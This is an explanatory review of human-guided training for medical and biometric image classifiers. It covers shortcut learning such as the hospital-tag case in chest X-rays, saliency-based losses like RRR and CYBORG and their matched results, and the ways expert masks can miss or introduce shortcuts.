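# Human-guided training of AI models: which failures of standard training remain

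## What human-guided training is and which failures it is meant to prevent

In human-guided training, experts give a machine-learning model more than the right answer for each example, usually by also marking which parts of the example matter. A radiologist may outline the diseased patch of a lung, or an eye tracker may record where she looked while reading the X-ray. Standard training uses only labelled examples, such as an image labelled "pneumonia", and adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. In *Taking Training Seriously*, Coglianese and Crum (2024) explain that standard training minimises error without guidance on "where to look" within an image, while human-guided training adds expert knowledge of where to look. Most of the research concerns image classifiers in medicine and in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by features such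 as the face or iris. Human-guided training is mainly meant to prevent some well-documented failures of standard training.

### The hospital tag

The most cited of these failures involves chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, on these X-rays. They trained one network on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. It scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

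AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. AUC is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of sick patients the model catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes.

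The network's AUC was 0.931 on the mixed images, higher than on Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) or NIH images alone (0.733). This happened because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). A rough calculation from those rates suggests that in about 73% of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by telling the two hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a model that ignored the images and achieved an AUC of 0.861 by ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

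Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Later retellings call this token the "hospital tag" and slightly oversimplify the finding. The heatmaps came from the hospital-naming network, so they show that the clue was available but are only indirect evidence that the pneumonia network used it. The token also wasn't needed to identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or compression could leave such traces all over an image. An expert who painted over the token would therefore have left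 dozens of other clues in place.

The strongest evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on the difference between hospitals comes from an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
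|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but unequal rates clearly raised the score at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

The hospital's identity is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such cases under this term and used a toy example that shows why ordinary testing misses them. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least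 three features could separate the two categories: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. The network learned to use position. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout could not reveal this, because all three features give the right answer on them. When position no longer matched the category, accuracy fell to chance.

Machine-learning practitioners normally split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a shortcut in the training set will also be in the test set, and a model that relies on it can still score well. The problem appears under distribution shift, when the model is used on data that differs from its training data, such as images from another hospital or camera, or a new kind of forgery. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever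 Hans behavior" as names for the same problem, the last after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal some shortcuts but may miss others. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a then-common type of COVID-19 detector, trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Pasting in the side marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping side markers changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size. But networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so part of the remaining performance may have come from shortcuts too.

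Larger and newer models still have this problem. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then ran four existing models on the results. Adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. In Ark+, a large general-purpose X-ray model, an added lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of that increase may be legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart when that wasn't requested.

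In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model pre-trained on X-rays and medical text used chest drains as a shortcut. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in an image can reveal the diagnosis. The paper cites an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. MedCLIP's gap was far smaller, 0.840 against 0.812, and the evidence for a shortcut is mostly the way the model's confidence rises in its later layers. That evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers also found that the drain labels were wrong in three of the five images they checked by eye.

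### Brittleness and underspecification

A model is brittle when a change that people would barely notice or would easily see past causes it to make mistakes. The change may be deliberate, as in an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. It may also be ordinary corruption such as blur, noise or poor contrast. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured the effect of such corruption on ResNet-50, a standard classifier of everyday photographs. ResNet-50 correctly classified 75.9% of clean test images, 19.7% after heavy pixelation and 10.0% after heavy motion blur. A bigger model trained on far more data correctly classified 86.2% of clean images, 55.5% after pixelation and 51.5% after motion blur.

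Distortion lowers people's accuracy too, so a drop in a model's accuracy does not by itself prove that the model is brittle. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that 58 of 65 distortion conditions significantly changed human accuracy, and they argue for comparing people and models at matched levels of human difficulty. People and models can still make different mistakes when their accuracy is equal.

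Brittleness and shortcuts need different remedies. A model might rely on the right part of an image and still change its answer when noise alters that part. Teaching a model where to look is therefore less likely to fix brittleness than to stop it from using a shortcut, such as a tag in the corner of the image.

Underspecification is harder to spot because it is a property of a training procedure and can't be seen in any single model. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and runs with different seeds produce different models. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on familiar test data. Such models may behave quite differently on new data. The team trained ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on clean images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones,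 and a model's accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more in their scores on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

In the hospital case the shortcut raises the test score, so a procedure that rewards only the score will favour it on every run. Under pure underspecification, a sound model can score as well as a flawed one, but nothing in the procedure favours the sound one. Expert knowledge looks most promising here, since it could help choose between equally accurate models. The seed experiments also show that a single run is weak evidence about a method, so researchers need to repeat training with several seeds and report the spread of results.

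### Saliency maps, expert masks and the hope behind guidance

To guide a model by region, researchers need to compare the regions an expert marked with those the model used. To find the latter, they generally use a saliency map, which shows which parts of the input influenced the output according to some explanation method.

The input gradient measures, for each pixel, how much the predicted probability would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. It is written ∂ŷ/∂x, where ŷ is the predicted probability and x is the pixel's value. The prediction is most sensitive to pixels with large positive or negative gradients. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) chose the input gradient in *Right for the Right Reasons* because it is quick to compute and describes the model's behavior close to the given input. They also note that when the input lies far from the boundary between two classes,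 the gradient can be near zero even for pixels that matter.

The class activation map, or CAM, works at a coarser scale. Towards its end a convolutional network holds a stack of small grids, f₁ to f_N, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The last layer gives every pattern a weight w for each class. The map for a class is the weighted sum, as Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues write it in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024):

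s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

Zech and colleagues' 49 squares were such a grid, seven by seven for an image 224 pixels wide, so a CAM can show a region but not fine details. Researchers disagree about how faithfully either kind of map reflects what drives the output.

An expert mask records human judgement about which parts of an input should or should not matter. Ross and colleagues use a grid of zeros and ones, where a one marks a part that should not matter for that input. Boyd and colleagues average several people's markings to get values between 0 and 1 for how much each part should matter. For X-rays, they used recordings of radiologists' gaze during routine report writing and gave longer fixations more weight. Hand-drawn and gaze-based masks are not interchangeable. *VISER* (2026), a study of fake-iris detection, points out that drawing requires people to turn what they perceive into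 a movement, which tends to lose much of their visual exploration. In most designs, a term in the training objective then penalises the model for disagreeing with the mask.

Human-guided training is meant to produce models that are "right for the right reasons". Ross and colleagues define this as having learned rules that generalize well and conform to what experts know about the problem. They argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behavior, then forcing the explanations to match expert knowledge should make the behavior match it too.

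They tested it on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner whose shade encoded the digit, and in the test images the shade was random. The unguided network got 99.6% of the training images right but 55% of the test images. After they penalised sensitivity to the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same network's level on ordinary digits. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted the only shortcut and could mask it exactly, which can't be done with the traces in Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

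### What it means to inherit a failure

Guidance may leave a familiar failure unchanged, so that the model loses as much performance at a new hospital as an unguided one would. It may make the failure less frequent, which could well justify the cost of annotation. It may also add a failure that the unguided model did not have. Coglianese and Crum warn that a radiologist's errors will propagate into the model and make it err on similar images. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) met a milder version of this problem in *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency*. They applied their gaze-derived masks only some of the time, because people tend to look at the human figures in a picture, which is little help if the task is to name the scene. Average performance can improve despite such new errors, so finding them requires comparing the models' results image by image.

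A guided model's score alone cannot show whether guidance helped, did nothing or did harm. If the model loses 0.05 of AUC at a new hospital, we also need to know how much an unguided model would have lost. We can't take that figure from another study, because differences in the training data can also change the loss. In Zech and colleagues' experiments, balancing the pneumonia rates cut the gap between familiar and new hospitals from 0.258 to 0.007, with the same type of network, the same number of patients and no expert marking. If the balanced network had also been guided, readers might have credited guidance with the improvement. The comparison has to be with an unguided model trained on the same data, with the same architecture and settings, over several seeds.

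Boyd and colleagues ran experiments of this form, training every model ten times with and without the human masks. On chest X-rays, guidance raised the mean AUC of one network, DenseNet, from 0.734 to 0.762. The standard deviation of the unguided runs was 0.024, nearly as large as the gain, so a single pair of runs could easily have been misleading. Two other architectures improved by 0.022 and 0.016, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But the test X-rays came from the same database as the training ones, so the result cannot show that the models relied less on any shortcut. Their face experiment is a better test of distribution shift, because the test set included fakes from image generators that the training set lacked. There, DenseNet's AUC rose from 0.528, barely above chance, to 0.714, so the model failed less often but still seriously.

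The comparison between the two models also depends on the measure used. Ma and colleagues count a shortcut whenever the heatmap highlights something unrelated to the category, such as the sky in a picture of a house. Guidance acts on which parts of the image the model uses, so a lower count is close to what the training enforces. Errors on shifted data are a more independent measure.

Comparison with even a well-matched unguided baseline cannot rule out that any additional signal would have helped, whether or not it carried expertise. Some current designs check for this. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) compares training data written with the help of people's gaze records, data written with those records shuffled across examples, and data written without gaze records.

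## How expert guidance is built into training

Developers can add expert knowledge to the training images, the network's architecture or the loss function, which is the formula whose value training is designed to minimize. Coglianese and Crum sort existing methods into these three groups. Experts can also correct the model's explanations between rounds of training.

### Blurring what people call irrelevant

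Changing the images is the simplest option, because the network and the loss stay the same. *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka, 2021) applies this approach to fake-iris detection, which aims to catch people who present a printed photo or a patterned contact lens to an iris scanner. The researchers asked 150 people at the University of Notre Dame to name the type of each iris image and highlight at least five regions that supported their answer. About five people annotated each image. None had training in the task, because there are no formally trained experts in examining iris images. The researchers kept annotations only from people who had correctly judged whether the iris was genuine.

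They then blurred each part of the image more strongly the fewer people had marked it:

σ = (σmax(1 − ρ))⁴ / σmax³

Here σ is the strength of the blur, σmax is its maximum and ρ is the fraction of annotators who marked that part. If σmax is 16, a part that nobody marked gets the full blur of 16, a part that half of them marked gets a blur of 1, and a part that everyone marked stays sharp. The team used eight values of σmax, from 2 to 16. They preferred blurring parts to blacking them out because blur can vary in strength, and because the network might learn the hard edges of a black mask as a feature.

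Their headline result is an error of 16.37%, against 29.78% for the winner of a 2020 fake-iris competition, but the comparison isn't matched because the winner was a separate entry. In seven further experiments, they tested on a type of fake left out of training, and human-guided blurring beat training without human marks each time. The unguided models had also trained on blurred images to make the comparison fairer, but Boyd and colleagues later reported that this had lowered those models' performance. Against an ordinary baseline on the competition's test images, human-guided blurring raised the mean AUC of three architectures by only 0.006 to 0.009. The standard deviation between unguided runs was more than 0.02, so the blurring may have had almost no effect.

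### Changing the architecture or the pretraining

Some networks contain attention blocks, which weight each part of an image so that later layers draw more on the heavily weighted parts. Developers can train these weights to follow human maps. Coglianese and Crum give the example of the global-and-local attention (GALA) block, which Linsley and colleagues modelled on the way people combine an overall impression of a scene with its details. This approach has the advantage of guiding part of the calculation directly, but it usually requires invasive changes that suit only one architecture.

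*CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about a new loss function, but it also tests human maps in the attention mechanism of an existing fake-face detector. The detector's AUC rose from 0.428 to 0.498, which is still no better than guessing. They tested only one detector, with its original settings, so the result is weak evidence about attention blocks in general.

MENTOR, a pretraining method that *VISER* cites, introduces guidance earlier. A network first learns to predict the human saliency map for each image. The developer then replaces the part that outputs the map with a classifier and trains the network on labels in the usual way. This needs neither a special architecture nor an explanation method during training. But nothing in the second stage penalises the network for learning a shortcut that helps it predict the labels, so the first stage's influence could fade.

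### Penalising the wrong reasons

Changing the loss avoids both problems: it works with many architectures and keeps guidance active throughout training. The loss that Ross and colleagues used to make their digit classifier ignore the grey squares is called Right for the Right Reasons, or RRR:

L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error. The index n runs over the training images and k over the classes. The label y_nk is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to that class for that image.

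The second term is the explanation penalty. The index d runs over the pixels, x_nd is the value of pixel d in image n, and A_nd is the expert mask, which is 1 if the pixel should not matter and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to the input. Where A_nd is 0, the product is 0, so sensitivity to unmarked pixels is not penalized. An image without annotations adds only its prediction error, so experts don't have to mark every image.

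The third term penalises large values of the network's adjustable parameters, θ_i, which is a common way to discourage the network from memorising the training data. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

RRR never rewards the network for using the right pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients there should be. Ross and colleagues chose to penalize use of the marked pixels rather than delete them because experts' masks may be imprecise. If a mask covers something useful by mistake, the network can still use it, but with a penalty.

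Choosing the penalty weight, λ₁, is difficult because the usual method, keeping the value that scores best on held-out data, can favour a model that relies on the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. In their test, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger weight reduced the model to guessing.

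One experiment tested the effect of the mask on images of five by five pixels, where two rules both gave the right answer. The first rule was whether the four corners had the same colour, and the second was whether the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. Unguided networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising the corners made them switch to the other rule once about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, had masks. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some.

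Guidance also changed how much data the network needed. With a mask that ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without guidance. When the mask ruled out only the corners, accuracy was below the unguided level until the training set was large enough, perhaps because the remaining rule was harder to learn. A developer who removes an easy shortcut may therefore need more data.

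Experts can also contribute when nobody knows which pixels to mark as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues trained one model, marked the pixels with its largest gradients as irrelevant, trained another model under that mask, and repeated the process. An expert can then choose among models that are similarly accurate for different reasons, a choice that underspecified training leaves open. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy.

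### Matching the human map

CYBORG, short for "ConveYs Brain Oversight to Raise Generalization", also pushes the model towards what people marked. It compares the model's class activation map (CAM) with a human map of the same size:

L = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_c 1[y_n = c] · [(1 − α) · MSE(h_n, s_n) − α · log p_n(c)]

N is the number of images in a batch, the group that training processes together, and n indexes those images. The index c runs over the classes, and 1[y_n = c] is 1 when c is the true class y_n and 0 otherwise, so only the true class counts. The model gives class c the probability p_n(c). The human map h_n and the model's CAM s_n are both scaled from 0 to 1, and MSE is the mean squared difference between their cells. The balance between the two parts is set by α. At α = 1 the human map has no effect and training is standard. The 2021 experiments used α = 0.5.

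Suppose the map has four cells, the person marked only the first, and the model highlights only the second. The human map is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the CAM is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so the map part of the loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the classification part is −0.5 × ln 0.9, or about 0.05, and the total loss is about 0.30. If the maps matched, the total would be about 0.05.

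At these weights the map has a strong influence. A model that highlights the wrong cell has a loss of 0.25 even when it gives the right answer a probability of 1, which is about the same loss as a model that highlights the right cell but gives the right answer a probability of only 0.61. The loss also doesn't depend on how far the highlighted cell is from the marked one, so highlighting the cell beside it adds as much loss as highlighting the opposite corner.

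Two papers define CYBORG's map comparison differently, so anyone who reimplements it should check which version the code uses. Boyd and colleagues printed the map term as a squared norm, which sums the squared differences, while *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors* (2023) gives it as their mean. With the sum, the mismatched example would have a loss of 1.05, and on a map of 49 cells the human part would count 49 times as much as with the mean.

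Boyd and colleagues chose the CAM partly for speed. It needs only the forward pass the network makes anyway, whereas newer methods such as Grad-CAM need an extra backward pass for every map.

### CYBORG's results

The strongest evidence for CYBORG comes from later matched comparisons by Boyd and colleagues, covering three tasks and three architectures. For the face task, 363 online workers had picked out the fake image in each pair and marked what gave it away. The test set held 100,000 real faces and 600,000 fakes from six image generators, five of which were not used in training. The iris task reused the 150 volunteers' annotations, and the X-ray task used radiologists' gaze. The table gives the range of mean AUCs across the three architectures.

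| Task | Training images | Unguided | CYBORG, general settings | CYBORG, tuned settings | Data an unguided model needed to match tuned CYBORG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake faces | 1,821 | 0.526–0.555 | 0.617–0.628 | 0.669–0.714 | more than 10 times as much |
| Fake irises | 765 | 0.877–0.885 | 0.905–0.916 | 0.917–0.929 | 2.4–2.6 times |
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 1,988 | 0.733–0.737 | 0.749–0.756 | 0.753–0.762 | 5.3–6.1 times |

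CYBORG beat the unguided baseline in all nine combinations of task and architecture, but the tuned results somewhat overstate its advantage. For each combination, the researchers tried 95 guided settings (19 values of α with each of five ways of comparing the maps) and kept the one with the best validation score. They did no comparable search for the unguided models. The general settings better indicate what a new user could expect, although the researchers chose them using the same three tasks. On faces, the general settings give roughly half the tuned gain.

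The claim that CYBORG reduces the need for training data also requires some qualification. The researchers used validation sets of 20,000 faces and 23,312 irises to choose settings and decide which stage of training to keep. A developer with only 1,821 labelled faces could not tune a model this way. The X-ray experiment, with 1,508 validation images, is closer to real scarcity. The extra faces given to the unguided model came from the same sources as the original ones, so they could teach it little about new generators. The multiples are also based only on the number of images and leave out the annotators' work, which came to 10,750 annotations for the faces. The radiologists' gaze records came from routine work, so the saving on X-rays looks more real.

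Boyd and colleagues also claim that CYBORG makes models less fragile, meaning that they generalise better to new types of data. The face results support this for images from new generators. The experiments did not include adversarial examples or corrupted images, so they don't show that the models are less brittle. Results sometimes varied less from run to run. The standard deviation of DenseNet's AUC fell from 0.050 to 0.013 on faces and from 0.024 to 0.004 on X-rays. The other two architectures were already stable on X-rays and changed little.

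How much of the benefit came from people's judgement depends on the task. On faces, the researchers replaced the human maps with the same central blob for every face and got higher AUCs than with the human maps (0.695 to 0.754). They attribute this to how they had aligned and cropped the faces, which put the informative features in the middle. The blob gave no clear benefit on irises or X-rays, where the human maps did help. The iris and X-ray gains are smaller than the face gains, but they are better evidence that marks on individual images were worth collecting.

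### Guidance from bounding boxes

Detailed marking is expensive, so Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether plain rectangles around objects would do. They compared four explanation penalties, including a version of RRR, on two standard collections of everyday photographs. Their own penalty, the Energy loss, is based on this fraction:

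EPG = Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺

For each pixel, A⁺ is its positive contribution to the class according to an explanation method, and M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Both sums run over all pixels, so EPG is the share of positive contributions that falls inside the box. The loss is −EPG, so minimizing it raises this share. The model doesn't have to use the whole box evenly, which is useful because a rectangle around a horse also contains some field. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% barely affected the results with this loss, while results with a penalty that required even use of the box got steadily worse.

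Marking boxes on just 25 images, 1% of one collection, raised the share inside the box by up to 23 percentage points. F1, a score that combines how many objects the model finds with how often it is right, fell by 0.3 points. Some guided models improved on both measures, but a better focus on the object usually reduced accuracy somewhat. The test photographs resembled the training ones, so context still helped. For example, a bicycle is more likely to appear in a picture that includes a person.

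Guidance was more useful when the context changed. In the training images of Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset, land birds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water. In the test images, each kind is equally likely to appear on either background. Boxes for 1% of the training images supplied information that the labels lacked, raising accuracy on the hardest group, waterbirds on land, from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. Rebalancing the data, which worked well for Zech and colleagues, isn't possible here because the training set has no land birds on water or waterbirds on land to give more weight to.

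Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the model to name the background and penalising it for using the bird. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. Since the same boxes helped in both directions, the benefit probably depends on the information in the boxes, not merely on adding a constraint. The main experiments did not include randomly placed boxes, which would have tested this directly. These figures also come from B-cos networks, which are built to give faithful explanations of their outputs, so ordinary networks may benefit less. And 56.1% is still close to guessing between two classes, even though a rectangle neatly separates the shortcut from the bird.

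### Correcting explanations in a loop

An expert who marks images before training has to guess which shortcuts a model might use. In an interactive loop the expert sees the model's explanations first. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide the loop into four steps:

1. Select: the program picks some images.
2. Explain: it shows the expert the model's prediction for each one, with a saliency map.
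3. Obtain: the expert corrects the label, the explanation or both.
4. Revise: the program retrains the model with the corrections.

The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the budget runs out. Its main advantage over checking labels alone is that the expert can object to a right answer reached for a wrong reason. The loop can also reveal an unexpected shortcut if the saliency map shows it.

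Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways to carry out the last step. Five, including RRR, change the loss, and the sixth adds counterexamples to the training data. On digits with planted squares, the unguided model scored 78.9%, and all six methods raised accuracy to between 96.6% and 99.1%. On pictures of clothing with similar squares, RRR raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, but a method called HINT left it at 58.2%. HINT is the only one of the six that rewards use of the right regions without penalising use of the wrong ones. Friedrich and colleagues argue that rewarding a right reason doesn't ensure that the model gives up a wrong one. CYBORG both rewards use of the right regions and penalises use of the wrong ones, because its squared difference covers marked and unmarked cells.

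On real photographs of skin lesions, none of the six beat the unguided model's 88.4%, so success on planted squares is a poor predictor of success on medical images. The experiments also used randomly chosen images, so they don't show how much expert time choosing them more selectively would save.

### Passing on written descriptions

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues hand most of the expert's part in the loop to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The expert only writes a short description of each class. The program then selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, assuming that shortcuts make images easy to classify. It computes a saliency map for each image and groups the highlighted pixels into a few regions. The vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives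 the image, the regions and the description, and assesses whether each region is relevant. A second prompt turns the assessments into yes-or-no verdicts. The rejected regions become the mask A in the RRR loss, and the classifier trains further with this loss.

On digits with planted squares, this worked almost as well as using exact masks. For a more realistic test, the researchers used knee X-rays with "L" and "R" tags added to half of the healthy training images but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Over seven seeds, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose by an average of 16 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6, and overall accuracy held steady. Balancing the groups by discarding images raised worst-group accuracy even more, but it sharply reduced overall accuracy and required labels showing which images contained a tag. The method also improved worst-group accuracy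 on skin photographs, where coloured bandages were the shortcut.

With GPT-4o as the vision-language model, 87% of the rejected knee regions contained part of a tag. With GPT-5 all of them did, and the gain rose to 20 points. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini only 42% did, but worst-group accuracy still rose by 9 points. Some of those masks did cover tags, so this isn't a clean test, but part of the improvement may not depend on accurate guidance. The medical experiments compared the method with the original classifier and three other remedies for shortcuts, but not with masks drawn by doctors. Koebler and colleagues asked 18 data scientists familiar with medical imaging to check the verdicts, and they agreed with 88% of the selected regions. Given the participants' background, their agreement is better evidence about visible tags and bandages than about subtle signs of disease.

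## What expert annotations miss or get wrong

An explanation penalty acts only on what experts have marked, so it can leave other shortcuts untouched. A small invented example shows how this happens.

### A worked example

Suppose a label y is equally often +1 and −1. The true feature is x₁ = y + ε, where ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A shortcut, x₂, equals y exactly in the training data, and an expert has marked it as irrelevant. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers with the sign of the result. Training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty on the shortcut's squared weight:

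L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + λw₂²

The first two terms are the squared error, with w₁² coming from the noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a linear model the gradient for each feature is its weight, so this is a simplified version of the RRR loss. Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₁ = λ/(2λ + 1) and w₂ = 1/(2λ + 1). The accuracies below are for normally distributed noise.

| λ | Weight of true feature | Weight of shortcut | Accuracy, shortcut intact | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
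|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 98% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 87% | 81% |

At λ = 1, the reversed shortcut exactly cancels the true feature and leaves only noise, so the model performs at chance. At λ = 9, the model does almost as well as the true feature alone would (84%).

If there is a second shortcut, x₃, that also equals y but that nobody marked, the model can bring the whole loss to zero by giving x₃ a weight of 1 and the other two features a weight of 0. This is the best solution for any positive λ, so a stronger penalty doesn't help. Reversing x₃ then makes every answer wrong. Because the penalty is zero, a developer who monitored only the penalty would think the guidance had worked perfectly.

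Most real shortcuts are less reliable than this. If the unmarked shortcut x₃ has its own independent noise of variance 1, the model gives it no weight when the marked shortcut is not penalised. As λ grows, x₃ and the true feature gain weight equally, each approaching 1/3, so penalising one shortcut makes the model rely more on another. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that Li and colleagues found the same pattern in practice.

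### Shortcuts inside the marked region

An expert's mask marks the part of an image the model should use, but a shortcut can be a feature of that same part. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with ColorMNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are shuffled or inverted in the test images. A simple network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images. In one case it classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The saliency map highlighted the zero, where an expert would want the model to look.

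If a model identifies digits by their colour, marking the background as irrelevant would not correct the error, and a loss that rewards attention to the digit would not penalise it. An expert could try to penalise the colour channels, but these also carry the digit's shape. Stammer and colleagues cite another explanation penalty that reached only 31% accuracy when the colours were inverted. They propose splitting a scene into objects and listing each one's shape, size, material and colour, so that an expert can rule out colour directly. This suits their artificial scenes of cubes and cylinders, but the relevant properties of an X-ray would be harder to list.

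Chest drains pose a similar problem in medicine. A drain for a collapsed lung often lies across the area a radiologist would mark, so a box around that area would include the drain, which a model can use as a shortcut.

### Signals that are spread out or invisible to people

Region marks also work poorly for signals that extend across an image, such as the scanner and processing traces that let Zech and colleagues identify the hospital from most individual squares of an X-ray. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) measured how much diagnostic information remains outside the expected region. Networks trained and tested on chest X-rays with the whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored 0.72 and 0.60.

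Some of that information is legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs and fluid around the lungs can show beyond a lung mask. When the researchers gave networks trained on full images only the exact outline of the lungs, performance on several conditions fell to around chance. Showing the surrounding rectangle restored much of the lost performance. A tight mask may therefore exclude real signs of disease, but loosening it may let networks use shortcuts again.

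Masks worked better on eye photographs. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, and networks given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for networks given the full image. Without the disc, AUC was between 0.44 and 0.58.

Other useful signals are invisible to people. Boyd and colleagues cite evidence that image generators leave traces in the frequency domain (the fine repeating patterns of an image). They also cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which people did no better than chance at recognising synthetic faces. In their own face experiment, they kept only the annotations from correct answers, but someone guessing between two faces is right half the time, so this filter can't remove all the uninformative marks.

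CYBORG penalises attention to unmarked regions, so it could steer a model away from traces left by image generators that people can't mark. Ignoring these traces might help a detector for compressed photos from social media, because detectors based on frequency analysis generalise poorly to compressed images.

### Copying the expert's mistakes

A wrong annotation can make a guided model worse than an unguided one. In the earlier example with one true feature and one shortcut, suppose both have independent noise of variance 1. Without guidance, each gets a weight of 1/3, and the model's accuracy falls to chance when the shortcut reverses. If the expert mistakenly marks the true feature as irrelevant, with λ = 9, its weight falls to 0.05 and the shortcut's rises to 0.48. The model is then right only about 19% of the time when the shortcut reverses.

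Coglianese and Crum point out that when a guided model makes a mistake, it may be hard to tell whether the expert or the model caused it. Developers can investigate by retraining the model without guidance and then with another expert's marks. If the error appears only with the first expert's marks, and does so across several seeds, those marks are the likely cause. This test requires many training runs and a second set of annotations.

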